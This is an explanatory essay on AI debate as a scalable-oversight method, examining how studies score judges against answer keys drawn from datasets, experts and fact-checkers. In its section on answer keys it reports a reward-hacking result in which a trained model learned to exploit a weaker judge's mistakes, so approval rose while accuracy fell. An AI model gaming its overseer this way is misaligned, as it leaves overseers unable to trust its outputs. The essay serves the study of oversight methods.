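# Scoring AI debate against expert consensus when the goal is to oversee systems that exceed experts

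## What is an AI debate study, and why does it need an answer key?

In an AI debate study, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who usually knows less than they do, picks one. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. These studies test debate as a proposed method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers compare the judge's choices with an answer key, the list of answers they treat as correct, and report the share that match.

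Suppose a doctor has prescribed a patient ten days of an antibiotic. On the fifth day she feels well and asks a chatbot whether she can stop. It replies that five days are enough for her infection, citing clinical trials among its reasons. She can't check the trials. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of American adults had turned to chatbots for health information within the past year. Yam reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that nearly all who use chatbots this way find the information helpful. That doesn't show the information is correct, and participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to medical advice from AI, often recognised inaccurate advice, but not always.

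Asking the chatbot to explain itself gives the patient more to read but may not settle the question. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out that an explanation doesn't necessarily describe how a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, reached its answer.

For now she can call a pharmacist. Scalable oversight concerns the case where the pharmacist also knows less than the chatbot. It also concerns training, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

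### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting two AIs against each other. Each AI answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case.

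One example debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to a point small enough for the judge to assess, without listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali.

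The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The opponent only has to expose one of the false steps that a liar must defend. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and an AI trained to win debates learns to be honest. Irving and colleagues called the claim an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings.

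There is also a mathematical reason to hope that debate can work. Suppose the judge is a fast but limited algorithm, H, instead of a human. On its own, H can settle only easy questions, by computing H(q) for a question q. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence x, H can settle any question whose answer is easy to check once found, because it only has to compute H(q, x). If a second agent replies with an objection y, the test becomes whether some x survives every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds a layer. With enough turns and perfect play on both sides, H can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

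Counting the prime numbers in an enormous range is one such problem. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. That small check settles the dispute, even though the judge could never have done the full count. However, the theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem. Human judges have prior beliefs, and Irving and colleagues worried that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

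Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so the first test used pictures. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct label while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a judge that saw no other part of the image. The judge chose the correct label for 88.9% of the images, compared with 59.4% when it had to identify the digit from six random pixels.

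This experiment departed from the proposal in two ways that later studies often copied. First, no AI of the time outclassed people at most tasks, so the experimenters hid information from the judge to give the debaters an advantage in knowledge rather than in reasoning. Second, they decided in advance which program would lie, although in the proposed game neither side has to lie and both may give the same answer. Experimenters must know the right answer to assign the liar, so they need an answer key to set up the debate as well as to score it.

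### Debate and consultancy in the laboratory

Later teams borrowed much of the format that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question had two candidate answers, one of them correct, and the researchers assigned a language model to defend each answer. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. The judge then read the transcript and chose one of the two answers.

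To learn whether a second debater helps, researchers need to compare debate with a condition that has only one. For this comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The patient with her chatbot is in much the same situation as this judge, and Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the experimental adviser is designed to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

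The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every adviser scores exactly 50%. There are two reasons for this rule. First, a debate always sets one right answer against one wrong one, so the judge starts from even odds. An adviser who was usually right would give the judge better odds before the conversation began, making the comparison unfair to debate. Second, Michael and colleagues wanted a worst case that represents a model whose raters cannot catch its falsehoods.

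The rule may also make consultancy too easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where debate beat consultancy on every task. They also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses. On text-only exam-type questions, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and an opponent must argue against it. Judges caught many more of the wrong choices in this format, but they also rejected more of the right ones. A judge who gets no help is a tougher comparison for debate.

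### What the key reveals

Without an answer key, researchers can count how often each debater wins but can't tell whether the winner argued for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often judges sided with them, which doesn't require a key. But they needed one to show that judges chose the correct answer more often when debaters were more persuasive.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a study can miss without an answer key. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model simply submitted solutions, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge's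 mistakes, which is called reward hacking. When a critic attacked each solution before the verdict, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and held. Anyone watching only the judge's approval would have thought the first run was going well. The researchers could detect the drop in accuracy because the problems had known answers, which they kept out of the debate training and used only for measurement.

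### Where the answers come from

Mathematics is an easy case because a program can compare a final answer with the reference answer. Most debate studies have had to get their answer keys from outside mathematics.

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with hard questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. General knowledge is little help with an invented story, so the judge had to rely on the debaters. When the debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team, judges chose the answer marked correct in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate's advantage disappeared (78% of debates and 80% of consultancies).

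Khan and colleagues got the same result soon afterwards on the same dataset, using models they had tuned for persuasiveness. With debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 54% and 78% in consultancy and 48% and 60% without help. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, so these figures are dated, but they remain the best-known evidence that debate can work. They depend heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues conceded that, without these, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

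Exams provide another kind of answer key, written by subject experts. Kenton and colleagues took question sets at college level and above, paired each correct option with a wrong one, and scored the judges against the dataset's labels. On most of these tasks, the debaters' advantage over the judges was greater ability rather than access to a hidden text. This is closer to the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve, and the results were weaker. Debate still beat consultancy, but judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves.

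Public controversies have no hidden story or examiner to supply the correct answers. Researchers can take labels from scientific papers and fact-checking datasets, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) for statements about COVID-19 and climate, or they can write the statements themselves. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote a hundred pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and consultancy produced no gain. The starting accuracy was low partly because the study was designed so that about half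 the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

### Truth, expert consensus and the key

Each of these keys records somebody's decision, which can be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate the answers the dataset marked as correct. The debaters found about 10% of them arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. From this, the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%. They had also told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked, so judging well in their study partly meant guessing the writer's intentions.

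On a medical question, expert opinion can differ from both the truth and the answer key. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five days of the drug cure the patient's infection as reliably as any longer course. Most specialists believe seven days are necessary, and whoever built the dataset copied "ten days" from a guideline that the specialists have since abandoned. The truth is then five days, the expert consensus (the broad agreement of a field's qualified researchers) is seven days, and the answer key is ten days. All three can differ because the answer is a number. On a true-or-false claim, at least two of them must match, which makes a discrepancy easier to overlook.

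Now a study stages a debate over whether the answer is five days or ten. A judge loses a point for following the evidence to five days and gains one for choosing ten, which neither the facts nor the specialists support. If the options are seven and ten, neither verdict can be true. The study's published "accuracy" is an agreement score, the share of verdicts that match the key. True accuracy, the share that match the facts, may be higher or lower.

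### Questions beyond the people who wrote the key

Such errors are a nuisance in a reading test, where careful filtering removes many of them, but they matter more given the purpose of debate. Khan and colleagues motivated their work with the prospect that AI systems will surpass expert knowledge, leaving no ground truth to rely on. Kenton and colleagues noted in their training study that a developer who had correct labels would simply use them. Experiments therefore need questions with known answers, even though debate is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer.

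Researchers work around this with sandwiching, which means choosing judges who know less than the experts who wrote the key and treating the experts' answers as the truth. This works best when those answers are beyond dispute. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the early tests used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many questions are less clear-cut and need nuance.

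The patient's question has a definite answer, but the specialists may have it wrong. A chatbot that tells her five days are enough may be mistaken, or it may have combined the evidence from the trials better than the specialists have. If the specialists wrote the answer key, a judge who accepts the chatbot's answer is marked wrong in both cases.

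## What did debate studies of contested claims find?

Many people who judge a medical or scientific claim already have an opinion about it, unlike the patient with the antibiotic, and that opinion can affect how they hear the arguments. Two teams have tested whether debate helps such people. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which most people had a view. Carro and colleagues chose scientific developments that most people had barely heard of, and asked each judge for a first guess. In both studies, human judges agreed with the answer key more often after a debate than before it, while consultancy produced no improvement. But the improvements from debate were modest, and the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it first appears.

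### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about the pandemic and chose 68 of them as judges, split evenly between people with mainstream views and sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

These judges assessed 121 claims, including that hydroxychloroquine reliably helps patients in hospital with COVID-19 and that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. At the start of a session, the judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then argued for three rounds, either as both debaters or as a lone consultant. It could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, but the judge saw only the arguments. The judge typed a short response after each round and gave a second verdict and confidence rating at the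 end. The team collected 448 usable sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

Judges' verdicts matched the answer key 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. In consultancy, the figure fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. These are net changes, since some judges switched from a wrong verdict to a correct one and others did the reverse. Across the 448 debates, corrections outnumbered harmful reversals (switches from right to wrong) by about 31. In consultancy, harmful reversals outnumbered corrections by about six.

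Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score measures this by squaring the gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, then averaging over all the answers. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. With debate, the judges' score improved from 0.272, slightly worse than always saying 50%, to 0.231. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and the most confident judges were markedly overconfident.

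The debaters mostly argued from evidence. According to classifications by GPT-4o and a Google model, debaters countered with conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Appeals to emotion were rare. Some of the arguments GPT-4o classified were its own, so this is weak evidence about how a person would have perceived the debates.

In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues also credit debate with an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Each figure is how often that group was right after a debate minus how often it was right after a consultancy. The figures are easy to misread as the gain from before a debate to after it. For all judges together, the gap between the two formats is 10.1 points (70.1 minus 60.0), whereas the gain over the course of a debate is 6.9. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap is not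 statistically significant, which means that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

The published gaps and odds ratios imply that mainstream judges were right about 71% of the time after a debate and sceptics about 69%. After a consultancy, mainstream judges were right about 56% of the time and sceptics about 64%. Mainstream judges therefore gained more from debate mainly because they did so badly with a single adviser. They may have been more willing to trust a confident expert, even one assigned the wrong side, but the study did not test this. The difference in gains may also be due to chance, since a difference this large would occur about one time in eight if debate helped both groups equally.

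The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. Every judge did consultancy first. The team then took 51 of the 68 into the debates, choosing them partly for thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers. The debate judges therefore had more practice, and the less careful people had been left out. The starting scores were close (63.2% and 61.4%), which is some reassurance. But a judge's second verdict depends on how well they follow the arguments, and the team had selected for a very similar skill. The comparison would be much cleaner if the same judges had done both formats, with half of them starting on debate. Nobody can tell how much of the ten-point lead is due to debate. The 6.9-point gain within the debates doesn't depend on the comparison, although it too comes from the selected group.

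The judges were already right on more than three in five claims before they heard any arguments. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Having lived through a pandemic, the judges in the debate studies may have had a similar advantage on claims about masks and vaccines.

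### Judges new to the topic

Carro and colleagues removed much of that advantage by using little-known topics, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computing, and asking ten specific questions about each.

Each judge first chose between two general statements about a topic. On supersonic aircraft, one statement said that humans have built planes that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the other said that they have never managed it reliably. The researchers called judges who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". The judge then answered a more detailed question about whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or funded exploratory research and lost interest. The second answer is false but fits the false general belief, so someone who holds that belief is likely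 to get the detail wrong too. People's general and specific answers matched in this way about two-thirds of the time.

After stating their confidence, the judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and then answered the question again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person took part only once, which rules out the practice effect that is a problem in the COVID-19 study. Of the 507 people in the five experiments, 92 judged an ordinary debate and 80 judged a consultancy.

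| Format and starting belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 2 | 6 |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 2 | 13 |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 11 | 10 |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 7 | 6 |

The overall rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate is statistically significant. It comes from the 23 judges who changed their answers, 19 of them for the better. In consultancy, a larger share of judges changed their answers (34 out of 80), but slightly more of them moved away from the truth than towards it. This is roughly what we would expect if people tend to follow an adviser who is wrong half the time.

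Most of the improvement from debate came from judges who started with mistaken beliefs, though they still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one afterwards. Neither their change nor that of the other judges was statistically significant when tested separately.

The study gives reasonable evidence that reading a debate improved people's answers, but much less evidence that they ended up more accurate than they would have with a single adviser (consultancy). The consultancy judges began at 51.3%, ten points higher than the debate judges, and a larger share of them were grounded. More than half of the debate judges' gain only brought them up to the accuracy of a coin toss. The final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, differ by about nine points, and with so few people a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

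Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects someone's wider understanding or only their answer to the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading the debate. Their accuracy was higher, but the researchers could not distinguish it from guessing.

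Debate raised average confidence by about 10 points and improved accuracy, while consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy. This matches the worsening Brier scores in the COVID-19 study, and the two experiments agree most closely on this finding. For the patient, it suggests that feeling more certain after a long talk with one chatbot is a poor guide to whether she has the right answer.

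Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. Among the pooled judges, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those with confidence of 85 or more. Only 28% of judgments reached that threshold, so an overseer who relied on it would need another way to settle the rest.

Combining several people's verdicts also helped. The researchers put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving confident votes more weight. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed the question in small groups after a debate, their confidence rose again but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

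### When the judge is an AI model

If debate is used to supervise large numbers of AI outputs, models will probably have to do much of the judging. Rahman and colleagues found encouraging results with model judges. Judging debates about the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o agreed with the key 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 70.7%, both about level with the human judges. The researchers then gave GPT-4o profiles of the human participants, including age, politics and beliefs about the pandemic, and told it to judge as that person. Its score rose to 78.5% when the debaters could see the profile and 77.3% when they could not. Debate did better than consultancy for every type of judge.

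It's unclear why pretending to be a particular person should make a model more accurate. In debates, GPT-4o matched the real people's verdicts 67.9% of the time without their profiles and 66.1% with them, so the reason is probably not that the profiles helped it reason as a human judge would.

AI judges also assessed 184 claims about climate change, and debate again gave steadier results than consultancy, where a wrong adviser could sharply lower accuracy. The researchers counted 146 of these claims as true, so a high score means little unless it is compared with the score of about 79% that a judge would get by always answering "true". In the abstract of the published version, Rahman and colleagues report that human judges also did better with debate on climate, with a lead of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably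 4.

Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit. Their AI judges answered about 80% of the questions correctly before any debate. After the judges read a debate, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

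To create AI judges that started out mistaken, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, while copies told to hold the true belief improved slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, given the same false belief, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions asked each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have been weighing one instruction against the other rather than revising a belief.

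They suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. That would explain why AI judges gained so much in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where only the debaters could read the story. A model that already has information about the Concorde would gain less from a debate about it. This explanation is plausible, but human and AI judges differ in many ways besides their knowledge, which the study did not vary separately.

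### What counted as correct, and who counted as mistaken

Carro and colleagues present their grounded and erroneous judges as counterparts of the mainstream and sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study, but the labels mean different things. "Erroneous" describes a judge who has just picked a statement on the debate's topic that the researchers consider false, while "sceptical" describes a judge's general outlook on the pandemic. A sceptic might be right about whether talking releases droplets that hang in the air, and after consultancy the sceptics' verdicts matched the answer key more often than the mainstream judges' did. Evidence that debate helps sceptics therefore does not by itself show that it corrects people who are wrong.

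The screening questions were also blunt. One asked whether COVID-19 was "a man-made virus", yes or no. Neither answer would have fit someone who suspected that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory.

The studies also differ in what counts as "correct". Rahman and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the existing label on a claim already in circulation. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, drawing the true ones from sources such as NASA's material on black holes and making up false ones of similar length and detail. No specialist in the ten fields checked the results.

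This probably matters little for most of the study's questions, since no one seriously doubts, for example, that supersonic airliners existed. Other questions depend more on wording. For 3D bioprinting, the study marks as true the general statement that the technology has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and marks as false the statement that nobody has yet achieved this. A surgeon who reserves the word "organ" for a working heart or kidney could reasonably choose the second statement, and the study would record that judgment as an error.

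Carro and colleagues avoided more heated subjects because, as they point out, the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs often lack an agreed right answer to score a judge against. Their own questions are easier to score but hardly controversial. People get them wrong because they haven't come across the facts. The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but not necessarily among the researchers who study the disease. Neither team set out to test questions on which experts disagree, or on which most of them are mistaken.

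Some researchers have made agreement with experts the explicit goal. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Climinator, a system in which AI advocates drawing on different sources argue over a claim and another model mediates. Its developers added an advocate who denied climate change and reported as a success that the discussion still converged on the scientific consensus. This is a sensible aim for a fact-checking tool when the evidence is so strong, but it is a limited test of debate, because a system that always returned to the consensus would pass whether or not the consensus was right.

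*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) staged debates on subjective questions, with no answer key, and measured which debater won. Several of its researchers also worked on the 2026 study. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage, which is why the 2026 debates had both sides write at the same time. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, even though the arguments for the opposite position were rated better in direct comparisons.

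That last result makes the studies that do have an answer key harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 very probably knew that supersonic airliners had flown, so the copy arguing that they had was defending its own view, while its opponent was not. Judges may have sided with the correct debater because the truth is easier to defend, or because the model argued better for what it already believed. Either explanation would produce the same score when the model's belief matches the answer key.

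## Where do the correct answers come from, and how reliable are they?

Rahman and colleagues took their correct answers about COVID-19 and climate from two datasets, Check-COVID and Climate-FEVER. Other researchers had built these to test whether fact-checking software can find a relevant passage and work out whether it supports a claim. A label can be good enough for that test and still be a poor guide to what is true, or even to what most experts think.

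### From a newspaper paragraph to a label

For *Check-COVID*, Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that searched six news outlets, including the New York Times, CNN and the BBC, for paragraphs citing a scientific paper on the coronavirus. Eight graduate students then worked through the results, four from the life sciences and four from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. Each student saw a news paragraph next to the abstract (the short summary) of the paper it cited.

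Given a paragraph about masks, for example, the student picks out or writes a checkable sentence such as "Cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks." The student then writes a version that contradicts it, such as "Cloth masks are just as effective at preventing infection as medical masks." This version changes the substance because Wang and colleagues discouraged words like "not", which a program could learn to treat as a sign of falsehood. Finally, the student marks the sentences in the abstract that bear on the question, and labels the original claim "supported" and the altered one "refuted".

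The finished dataset has 505 supported claims, 504 refuted ones, and 495 labeled "not enough information". Wang and colleagues created this last group by pairing a claim that a student had written with a sentence from the abstract that the student had not chosen as evidence. The label therefore describes the pairing, not how much scientists know.

A debate study needs claims that are either true or false, so at some point it has to treat "this abstract supports the claim" as "the claim is true". The procedure doesn't include checking how many researchers agree with the abstract or looking for papers that reached a different result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their source, a large collection of coronavirus papers, probably contains many other abstracts relevant to any given claim. Many of the labels surely match the expert consensus anyway, but the dataset doesn't record which ones.

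Because of the hand-made negations, a single mistaken abstract can put two errors into the answer key. If the paper is wrong and cloth masks work as well as medical ones, both of the student's sentences have the wrong label. If cloth masks are instead slightly worse, both sentences are false, but one is labelled "supported".

Wang and colleagues had a language-processing student review every annotation and had the annotators review one another's work. They also proofread all the claims. But they did not compute an agreement score, which measures how often two students working separately choose the same label. They say this was difficult because the annotators wrote their own claims. A second student could still have labelled a sample of finished claims without seeing the first student's answers.

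Rahman and colleagues describe the labels as expert-verified. The verifiers were students, half of them from outside the life sciences, who checked sentences against abstracts. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the results of fact-checking are "entirely dependent on the source of truth used".

### Five sentences from Wikipedia

The climate labels come from *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), which collected more than 3,000 claims from the web, half from scientifically informed sources and half from sources sceptical of climate change. Climate scientists then voted on which claims were clear enough to check, leaving 1,535. They did not judge at this stage whether the claims were true.

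For each claim, software picked the five Wikipedia sentences it rated most relevant. Annotators then voted on whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. The majority vote determined the sentence's label, and a tie counted as "not enough information". A fixed rule combined the five labels into one for the claim.

| Label | What the five sentences include | Claims |
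|---|---|---|
| Supports | At least one that supports, none that refutes | 655 |
| Refutes | At least one that refutes, none that supports | 253 |
| Disputed | At least one of each | 153 |
| Not enough information | None that supports or refutes | 474 |

A single sentence can decide a claim's label. If two annotators agree that one sentence from Wikipedia supports a claim and the other four are irrelevant, the claim counts as supported. Diggelmann and colleagues describe collecting five votes per sentence, but the average was 2.4, and in six of the ten batches every sentence had exactly two. When two annotators disagree, the dataset records the tie as a lack of information.

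A claim is labelled "disputed" when the annotators found some sentences that support it and others that contradict it, whether or not scientists disagree about it. One disputed claim is that an article in *Science* showed that carbon dioxide rose 200 to 1,000 years after temperatures did. Before calling this claim true or false, a judge would have to decide whether it is about the article, the ancient climate or the cause of warming today.

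Diggelmann and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. Simply counting how often two people choose the same label is misleading, because they will sometimes match by luck, especially if one label is very common. Alpha compares the disagreement observed, D<sub>o</sub>, with the disagreement expected if someone dealt out the same labels at random, D<sub>e</sub>:

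α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

A score of 1 means the annotators agreed perfectly, and a score of about 0 means they agreed no more than random labels would. Climate-FEVER averaged 0.334, and its ten batches ranged from 0.091 to 0.522. At that average, the annotators disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance. For example, if random labels would differ 60% of the time, the annotators' labels differed about 40% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

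The annotators were deciding whether a particular sentence supported a particular claim, which can be hard even when the science is settled. The answer key can therefore be unreliable even where the expert consensus is firm, and the low figure doesn't mean that climate scientists disagree about the climate. Diggelmann and colleagues attributed the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and observed that training the annotators could help.

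They also argued that contrary evidence can at best refute a claim, and that "it is impossible to assign a final verdict". They gave each claim an overall label only to measure how well a baseline program performed.

A debate with one right side and one wrong side cannot use claims labelled "disputed" or "not enough information", which make up 41% of Climate-FEVER. Diggelmann and colleagues thought the disputed claims especially useful because real-world claims are so often disputed.

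### Claims that never reached the judges

For the COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the Check-COVID claims against six criteria, then selected 121 of the results by hand. Among other things, the false version of a claim had to be plausible, and the claim had to be one that reliable sources could settle. Under the last criterion, GPT-4o had to remove vague or outdated claims, including "facts that were true in 2019/2020 but may not be now".

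This rule makes sense because case counts change from week to week, and a judge who answers for today shouldn't lose a point for disagreeing with a label from 2020.

The rule also tends to catch claims where the world stayed the same and the experts changed their minds. In the antibiotic example, "This infection needs ten days of treatment" was accepted as true while the guideline was in force. The infection hasn't changed, but specialists have learned more about it and abandoned the guideline. To a screener comparing sources from different years, the claim looks the same as an out-of-date case count.

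If the screen works as intended, the remaining claims are those on which the original label and later expert opinion agree. A judge can do well on these either by working out what experts say and deferring to them or by weighing the evidence. Claims on which expert opinion changed could help distinguish these approaches, because a judge who noticed in 2020 that the evidence for the accepted view was thin would have answered differently from one who followed the experts of the time.

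Some claims remain correct because they are worded so that later findings don't affect them. One of the 121 claims is that molnupiravir, an antiviral drug, had produced promising results in early cell and animal studies. That is true whether or not the drug later helped patients.

The labels affected the evidence as well as the scoring. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters web pages from factual sources for the true version of each claim and from misinformation sources for the false one. The factual sources were easy to find, but the researchers often had to search unreliable websites deliberately for the others. This is a fair imitation of what people find online if the labels are right. But if a label is wrong, the debater defending the truth has to rely on pages collected as misinformation, so the debate has little chance of exposing the error.

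### Do fact-checkers agree?

Professional fact-checkers may be a better source of answers because they usually consult several sources, talk to specialists and publish their reasoning. Different organisations sometimes check the same claim, so researchers can compare their verdicts.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared two major American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had checked only one in ten of the statements. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on ambiguous statements, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

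Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They used a program to match 749 claims from Snopes, a website best known for investigating rumours, with claims from PolitiFact. The two sites rated 521 of them identically and 228 differently. The researchers then read the 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

In 98 cases the ratings differed because Snopes uses finer categories, including "Scam" and "Satire". In another 59, the fact-checkers emphasised different things. For example, both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" rather than "False" because their office budgets had gone up. In 57 cases the fact-checkers were rating claims that differed in a key fact. Timing explained another 13 cases. When Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had received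 a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, it chose "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated the same claim "False".

The one real conflict left was over whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. In a 2014 column, he had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

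Lim's findings and those of Lee and colleagues can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Lim measured how consistently two organisations placed a statement on a scale. Lee and colleagues counted direct contradictions, after setting aside every difference they could explain. Before those adjustments, 30% of their ratings differed, and 26% still did when they merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False". The studies also used different material. Lim studied statements by presidential candidates, who sometimes choose ambiguous words on purpose, whereas Snopes covers a much wider range of rumours.

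*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated the same statements by President Trump. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and almost completely on whether they were false. However, the Post's database contained only statements it considered false or misleading, which left limited room for disagreement about the basic verdict.

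Lee and colleagues' finding of only one conflict should also be discounted somewhat. When they tested their matching program on Lim's data, about a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, *Matching claims appendix*, 2023). They describe checking by hand only the pairs with different ratings, so some of the 521 agreements may also involve two different claims. Most fact-checks give a verdict of "False" or "Mostly False", so even unrelated claims will often get the same rating by chance. A raw count of matching ratings, unlike alpha, does not correct for this. The organisations also don't work in complete isolation, since PolitiFact's article about DMX cited the one by Snopes.

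Fact-checkers' labels are probably reliable on plain falsehoods and less reliable in the middle of the scale. A debate study also has to convert the scale into true and false, and "Half True" has no obvious place in a two-sided debate. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined 858 of PolitiFact's articles and found that 33% gave a single rating to a statement containing several claims. A politician who gets one fact right and another wrong might be rated "Half True", although neither claim is half true. They also judged that 11% of the articles rated something nobody could check, such as a prediction. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described assigning a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one.

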